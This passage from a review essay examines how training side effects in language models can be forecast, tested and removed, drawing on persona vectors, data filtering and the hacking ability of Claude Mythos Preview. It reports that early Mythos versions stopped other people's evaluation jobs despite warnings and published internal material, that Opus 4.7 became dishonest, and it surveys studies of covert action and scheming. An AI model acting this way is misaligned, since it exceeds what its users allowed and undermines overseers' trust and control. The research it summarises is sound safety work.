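| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method got the direction right in three of the four cases, though it badly underestimated the effect for Reagan, and it was wrong about New York. Keyword searches and a model reading the text detected none of the four. However, the researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as the prediction, which a developer could not do without knowing the outcome.

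Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, test for a named trait. One prompts a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and subtracts the average activations to get a direction $v$. To screen a training example, one compares the activations for its answer with those for the answer the model would have given itself:

$$\text{projection difference} = \frac{(h_{\text{training}} - h_{\text{own}}) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

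If $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the activations are $(2, 1)$ for the training answer and $(1, 0)$ for the model's own answer, their projections onto $v$ differ by $2.0 - 0.6 = 1.4$. A large positive difference suggests that learning the training answer would strengthen the trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this comparison can catch examples that ordinary content filters miss. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests it might work because fine-tuning can act like adding a constant vector to the activations. If that vector lies along a persona direction, it brings out behaviour the model could already produce.

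*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these directions appear early in pre-training, and that vectors from that stage could still steer the model after post-training. This makes it plausible to screen post-training data before post-training begins, though steering a model is easier than predicting how far training will move it.

Someone has to choose the trait, however. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, avoided this by using sparse autoencoder features to search for any concept that separated preferred from rejected answers in a preference dataset. Training on preferences increases the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ according to its reward $r$:

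$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If flattery adds 0.5 to the reward and $\beta = 0.25$, a flattering answer becomes $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely relative to an otherwise equal one, whether or not anyone meant to reward flattery. Using this method, the researchers found that Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, made a model easier to jailbreak (to trick into ignoring its safety training). A list of concepts like flattery gives a developer hypotheses to test, but not the size of each effect.

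In their study of emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards. The activations explained 22% to 52% of the variation in harmlessness between questions, and in the best case the typical prediction error fell from 24 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. But fitting the predictor required scores from the fine-tuned model, so developers can't use it to find out whether a new dataset is harmful, though it could help them choose which questions to test. The evidence comes from two closely related Qwen models.

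### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

Training-data attribution works backwards from a behaviour to estimate how much each training example contributed to it. Under the gradient account of transfer, the relevant examples are those whose gradients align with the gradient for the unwanted answer. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies this approach to insecure-code examples and the harmful answers given by models trained on them. More elaborate methods also account for the curvature of the loss.

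The best check on an attribution method is to remove the examples it ranks highest and retrain. *Concept Influence* (2026) does this with bad medical advice, insecure code and other flawed data, and notes that examples of the same kind can differ in how much misalignment they cause. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found differences, large enough for attribution to identify the worst examples, but the worst examples varied by model. This qualifies Ye and colleagues' finding that 72% of their datasets had the intended side effect in all five other models they tested. A dataset may harm many models even if the examples to delete are different for each one.

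### What forecasts cannot yet cover

Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the training text exists before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the answers change as the model learns. A forecaster could read the prompts and the reward rule, but would also have to predict which answers the model will produce. Bhalla and colleagues' method goes beyond supervised fine-tuning, but still needs a fixed set of answers to compare.

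Mixtures of datasets are also hard to forecast, because an average can obscure the effect of a small part of the data. If 1% of examples shift the activations by 5 units along a persona direction and the rest have no effect, the average shift is only 0.05, yet the model might learn to behave differently on prompts resembling that 1%. Ye and colleagues' datasets had about 150 examples and Chen and colleagues' had 1,000, while a company may combine many much larger ones. Chen and colleagues' forecasts held up when flawed examples made up 10% to 50% of real chat data, but smaller shares and interactions between several datasets remain untested.

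Forecasts are also much weaker when nobody supplies a list of behaviours. Ye and colleagues had a model make four open-ended guesses about each dataset. The best of the four fully matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets, partly matched it for 37%, and matched it weakly or not at all for the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest using their breadth score as a general alarm, since it correlated strongly (0.79) with the number of failure modes that rose. A developer could use the alarm to decide when to look for problems, but not which ones to look for. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested it on failure modes left out of the system's training.

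Multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove 244 of 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering reduced the added misalignment from 1.28 to 1.17 percentage points, but deleting 244 examples at random reduced it further, to 0.73. In simulated conversations of up to 30 turns, a judge rated how concerning the model's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.95 without filtering and 2.91 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was a hard test because UltraChat contains little misalignment to remove, but the results give no evidence that better multiple-choice scores led to better behaviour in conversation.

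## The safety argument from unpredictable transfer

Forecasts of side effects can help a developer decide which datasets to test, but they can't establish that a model trained on mathematics and code will be unable to do anything dangerous. The safety argument built on this has four premises:

1. Training a model for useful skills can also raise hazardous ones.
2. Developers cannot say beforehand which hazardous abilities will rise, or by how much.
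3. Tests after training find mainly what testers look for and manage to elicit.
4. Removing a hazardous ability without losing useful ones is difficult.

The conclusion is that developers cannot base precautions on what they trained a model to do. Useful training can produce hazards, which would matter much less if developers could forecast them, test for all of them or remove them cleanly. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on how well forecasting, testing and removal work in practice.

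### Hacking ability in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it withheld from the public, largely because of the model's hacking ability. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software so they could find and repair flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the model's cyber capabilities "are a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". Agentic skills let a model carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. A shorter overview of *Project Glasswing* explains that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find its vulnerabilities.

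The size of the gain depended on the skill. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of the known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. The relative gap was much wider when the models had to build an exploit, a working attack that uses a known flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15.

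Those figures come from Anthropic, but outside tests also found an improvement. In the first round of tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected one.

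*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

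Anthropic's explanation of where the ability came from is plausible. Comparing this model with one trained without the general coding and reasoning data would establish transfer, but the company hasn't published that comparison. It also hasn't disclosed how much security material the training data contained, so outsiders can't rule out that the model was trained directly on hacking.

Repairing software and attacking it are similar skills, since both require reading code and noticing where it does something its author didn't intend. On Thorndike's account, skills transfer because of such similarity, so it supports the premise, though one might object that "transfer" is too grand a word for skills this close. The similarity also makes the premise less alarming in one respect, because a developer who trains a model to repair code can expect it to get better at attacking code. Cases where nobody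 would have guessed the connection are more difficult.

Controlled experiments have produced large transfer gains, such as from mathematics to programming, though not on hazardous tasks. It would be odd if only harmless abilities could improve this way. Still, the premise is only that useful training *can* raise hazardous abilities, not that it always will. Mythos Preview did worse than both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 on one automated biology test in Anthropic's system card, even though it was better at nearly everything else.

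### Whether trends make surprises small enough to plan for

Scaling laws have limits that make individual abilities hard to forecast, but a developer may not need to forecast them. If general capability grows steadily and hazardous abilities roughly follow it, a developer could estimate how capable models will be in six months, assume they will have the most dangerous abilities plausible at that level, and prepare for those.

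METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier models, uses a version of this approach. Its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max extrapolates capability trends to judge whether further development could soon produce models that can automate AI research or spread beyond human control. The assessment covers the following six months, provided the trend doesn't break. That condition is reasonable, but it excludes the possibility that the argument from unpredictable transfer is concerned with, which is a break in the trend.

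Anthropic has a way to look for such breaks. Its system card for Mythos Preview introduces an internal index that places models and benchmarks on one scale, adapted from Epoch AI's. In the usual form of this method, model $m$'s expected score on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(a_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $a_b$ is how sharply the score rises with capability, and $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Fitting the formula to many models and benchmarks at once gives each model a single capability score, which one can then plot against time.

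The capability trend steepened at Mythos Preview. Anthropic's models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as before, depending on which earlier model is used as the start of that period. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks were hard enough. With $a_b = 1$, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and one more unit of capability raises this to 73%. If the model's capability is already four units above the benchmark's difficulty, the same improvement raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide.

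Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to advances in human research. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't check this. If Anthropic is right, the case shows a general weakness of extrapolation, which can't account for discoveries that nobody has made yet. Anthropic did get some warning, but only after training had begun, when early signs suggested that the model would be very capable.

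Surprises of this size may still be manageable. On Epoch AI's central estimate, a developer who had prepared for hacking abilities six months ahead of trend would have been unprepared for Mythos Preview, but preparing for abilities a year ahead would have covered most of the estimate's interval. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead.

A margin that is safe for one ability may be too small for a long list of them, however. Suppose a model's abilities in 20 hazardous areas vary independently around their trends, with a standard deviation of three months. The chance that a given ability is more than six months ahead is about 2.3%. The chance that at least one of the 20 is that far ahead is

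$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^{20} \approx 37\%$$

In practice the deviations would be correlated, because one research advance can improve many abilities. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one surprise but raises the chance of several at once.

Time ahead of trend is also a poor guide to consequences. The index put Mythos Preview months ahead, but on ExploitBench, another benchmark in Cheng, Lucas and colleagues' article, the model achieved the most serious kind of success on 21 of 41 flaws. None of the other models achieved this on any flaw when run with the same surrounding software.

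Trends therefore weaken the claim that developers can't predict how much hazardous abilities will rise, at least for abilities with a year or more of measurements. They are less useful for predicting which abilities will rise, since many have no benchmark.

### What tests after training find

When Anthropic first assessed Mythos Preview, no public benchmark was hard enough to measure the model's ability to develop exploits. Anthropic instead had the model search for unknown flaws in real software and try to exploit them, which demonstrated the ability but did not measure it precisely. The benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared only in the weeks after the announcement.

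Results also depend on how much effort testers put in. The AI Security Institute gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the simulated attack. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so its score is a lower bound. Even a model in use for months can prove better than its published score. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic later revised Opus 4.6's CyberGym result from 67% to 74%, which cuts Mythos Preview's lead on that test from 16 percentage points to 9.

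The system card also reports that the software running some of Anthropic's tests had limited models to a fifth of the text they could handle. Late in its evaluation, Anthropic found other oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities, and it acknowledges that it may not have found them all.

Actual use revealed behaviour that the tests had missed. Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before making an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to staff on 24 February 2026. Early versions still went on to do things their users had not wanted. When a researcher asked one to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped everyone's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. Another published internal technical material on a public website. Anthropic writes that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed these versions internally. It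 had struggled to imitate, in automated tests, the long sessions on networked computers where the behaviour occurred.

Outside assessors usually have less to work with. For Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, METR (2026) relied mainly on known trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests during 10 business days of access. This may be a sensible use of limited time, but an assessment that starts from the developer's results will miss many of the things the developer missed.

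A counterargument is that testing has worked in the cases people know about. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's hacking ability before any public release. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before they told the public. They did not explain how the models acquired the ability, but they caught it early.

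These were real successes, but both companies were looking for such abilities. Anthropic has tested hacking skills for years, and the joint statement describes testing cryptographic capabilities as a deliberate practice. The cases show that testers can find hazards they test for. Estimating how many they miss would require counting the abilities discovered only after release, and some of those may still be undiscovered. The premise therefore holds up well, although broad, carefully monitored internal use before release partly makes up for what tests leave out.

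### When developers test again

Developers keep changing a model after its first tests, so they need a rule for when to repeat them. The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In 2025, it required a full assessment if a model had become notably more capable on automated tests in risky areas, which the policy defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated.

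Effective compute adjusts the amount of computation used in training for better methods:

$$C_{\text{effective}} = C \times e$$

Here $e$ is how many times more computation an older reference method would need to get the same result. Doubling both the computation and the efficiency of the methods therefore quadruples effective compute. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, while OpenAI's 2023 draft aimed for tests at every doubling. The difference between these thresholds suggests that nobody had derived them from evidence about when dangerous abilities appear.

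Such a trigger works for an ability that rises with general capability, as hacking apparently did in Mythos Preview, but it works poorly for abilities that depend on the content of a small dataset. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples caused emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and fine-tuning of that size takes a negligible share of the computation used to train a large model. The six-month rule would eventually catch an accumulation of such changes, but staff might use the changed model for much of that time.

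Anthropic dropped its numerical trigger in the third version of its policy, adopted in February 2026, and now publishes regular risk reports. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must explain how the new model affects the report's analysis. This leaves more room for judgement, which helps when an important change doesn't show up in the amount of computation used. But a model that gained one hazardous ability without improving overall might not meet the condition, and the developer would have to find that ability before knowing that it mattered. In practice, Anthropic publishes a system card with every major release, so such a model would still go through the standard tests.

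Anthropic's most consequential precaution in this case was to withhold Mythos Preview. A footnote in the system card makes clear that the policy did not require this either. Anthropic withheld the model because of what the tests had found.

Another weakness of tying tests to releases is that a model can change while its name stays the same. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the stronger one that partners received in April. In the AI Security Institute's first round of tests, the model could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial system. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts when the institute tested again about a month later. Someone who relied on the first result would have underestimated the version in use.

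The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more flexible, letting developers schedule lighter tests during development according to time, computation, stage of training, user access or new tools. For abilities that arrive by transfer, the most useful trigger is probably a substantial change to the training data or the reward. A developer could run a broad set of light tests after each such change, and follow up with more intensive ones when a score falls outside its expected range. This would work only if something in the broad set were related to the hazard, but it could work even if the model hadn't become more capable overall.

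### Filtering hazardous data out of pre-training

The most direct way to keep a model from having a hazardous ability is not to train it on material that teaches that ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological weapons. To find these documents, they searched for a list of terms and ran a classifier on the matches. This filtering added less than 1% to the computation for training.

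The filtered models scored close to chance on proxy questions for dangerous biological knowledge, and no worse than the unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The removal was also hard to reverse. It held up through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the dangerous material, whereas methods that suppress knowledge after pre-training usually fail within a few dozen steps. This is strong evidence against the unqualified claim that hazardous knowledge can't be removed without losing useful knowledge.

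The protection partly disappeared when the researchers put relevant text in the prompt, as a search tool would. The filtered models could use this text because they lacked only the facts, not the general ability to read a technical passage and reason from it, which is one of the main things people want from a language model. Tests of unrelated knowledge also don't measure how much legitimate virology the filtering removed.

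Later work has tried to remove less training data. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for a hazardous subject, while keeping related knowledge such as biology. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents did less damage to other abilities for the same reduction in medical ability. Filtering worked better in larger models. An unfiltered model needed only one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model. Even the largest models had fewer than two billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

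Filters always miss some documents, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method meant to make those misses less harmful. The method directs what the model learns from labelled hazardous text into a set of weights that the developer later deletes. Relearning the deleted knowledge took seven times as many steps as after a standard unlearning method, though this was again in a small model.

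Filtering can be less effective when the filter is weaker or the subject is harder to filter. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data cut its margin above guessing on a test of that knowledge by about a third, without significantly harming its useful abilities.

All of these experiments removed *knowledge*, much of which appears in a fairly small set of identifiable texts. Hacking is different if Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview is right. By the with-and-without definition of transfer, filtering out source $S$ removes only the part of an ability that depends on $S$. Suppose a model scores 60% on a hacking test with all its training data and 52% without any text about security, because it learns most of the skill from ordinary code. Filtering out all the security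 text would then lower the score by 8 points, and developers would have to stop training on code to lower it further.

Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.7, which it released shortly after Mythos Preview was announced. During training, it experimented with ways to reduce the model's hacking ability while preserving its other abilities. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the model as ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar to it in hacking. The experiment may have worked, or the general gains may have been too small to raise hacking ability by much. Nobody outside the company can tell which without a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the ordinary way.

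For its most capable models, Anthropic mainly relies on controlling access. Partners could use Mythos Preview only for security work, while probes monitored its activations for misuse. In October 2026 the company introduced three tiers of access to its strongest models for security professionals, and those who qualify for higher tiers have fewer requests blocked. These measures leave the ability in the model, so they depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Filtering therefore matters most for open models, which anyone can download and retrain.

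So removal looks promising where a hazard depends on specialised facts, but much less so where it consists of ordinary skills used for harm.

### Whether good values transfer as far as abilities

An unexpected ability would be less dangerous in a model that reliably used it well. Nate Soares argued in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022) that developers shouldn't count on this, because capabilities will generalise further than good values. He reasoned that feedback from the world corrects mistaken beliefs and bad plans on every subject, so many different kinds of training lead towards the same general competence. In his view, goals get no comparable correction, because a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal gets no sign of error when it succeeds.

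Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and this produced minds that could do physics and engineering but also invented contraception. Human abilities extended far beyond the conditions that shaped them, but the goal of passing on genes did not.

Quintin Pope disputed the analogy in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a sudden leap in generality. Pope argued that evolution could shape how brains learn but could not pass on what each person had learned, and that human abilities grew rapidly once culture began to pass it on. AI training already adjusts what a network knows and does directly, so he saw no similar leap to be gained from preserving learning that was previously lost.

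In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argued that a model should learn what people value before it can do anything very powerful, because judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, and human writing is full of such judgements. This is a persuasive argument that models will know human values, but a weaker one that they will act on them, since a model can know that advice is harmful and still give it.

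Recent experiments show that good dispositions can transfer. For example, training on sound answers undid the misalignment in Askin and colleagues' models. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 45% to 9%, and some of the benefit remained after post-training. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 to reason about written principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

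That last result is hard to interpret because the trained model also recognised more often that it was in a test, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert actions. Bad dispositions spread too, and can come along with useful skills, as when business training contributed to Claude Opus 4.7's dishonesty. Inoculation prompting can partly separate the skills from the bad dispositions, but the bad behaviour sometimes reappears under particular prompts. The evidence so far doesn't support a general rule that either abilities or values generalise more widely. Soares's claim is also about systems that become much more capable than today's in a short time, so good behaviour in current models can't refute it. Critics can fairly complain that this makes the claim hard to test in advance.

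Mythos Preview complicates the dispute in a different way. Anthropic describes it as the best-aligned model it had released, on essentially every dimension it could measure, and also as probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Its comparison is with an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Suppose a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one, but each incident does five times as much harm and people give the model four times as much unsupervised work. Expected harm then changes by a factor of

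$$0.1 \times 5 \times 4 = 2$$

The model's values have transferred well by any ordinary test, and the expected harm has doubled.
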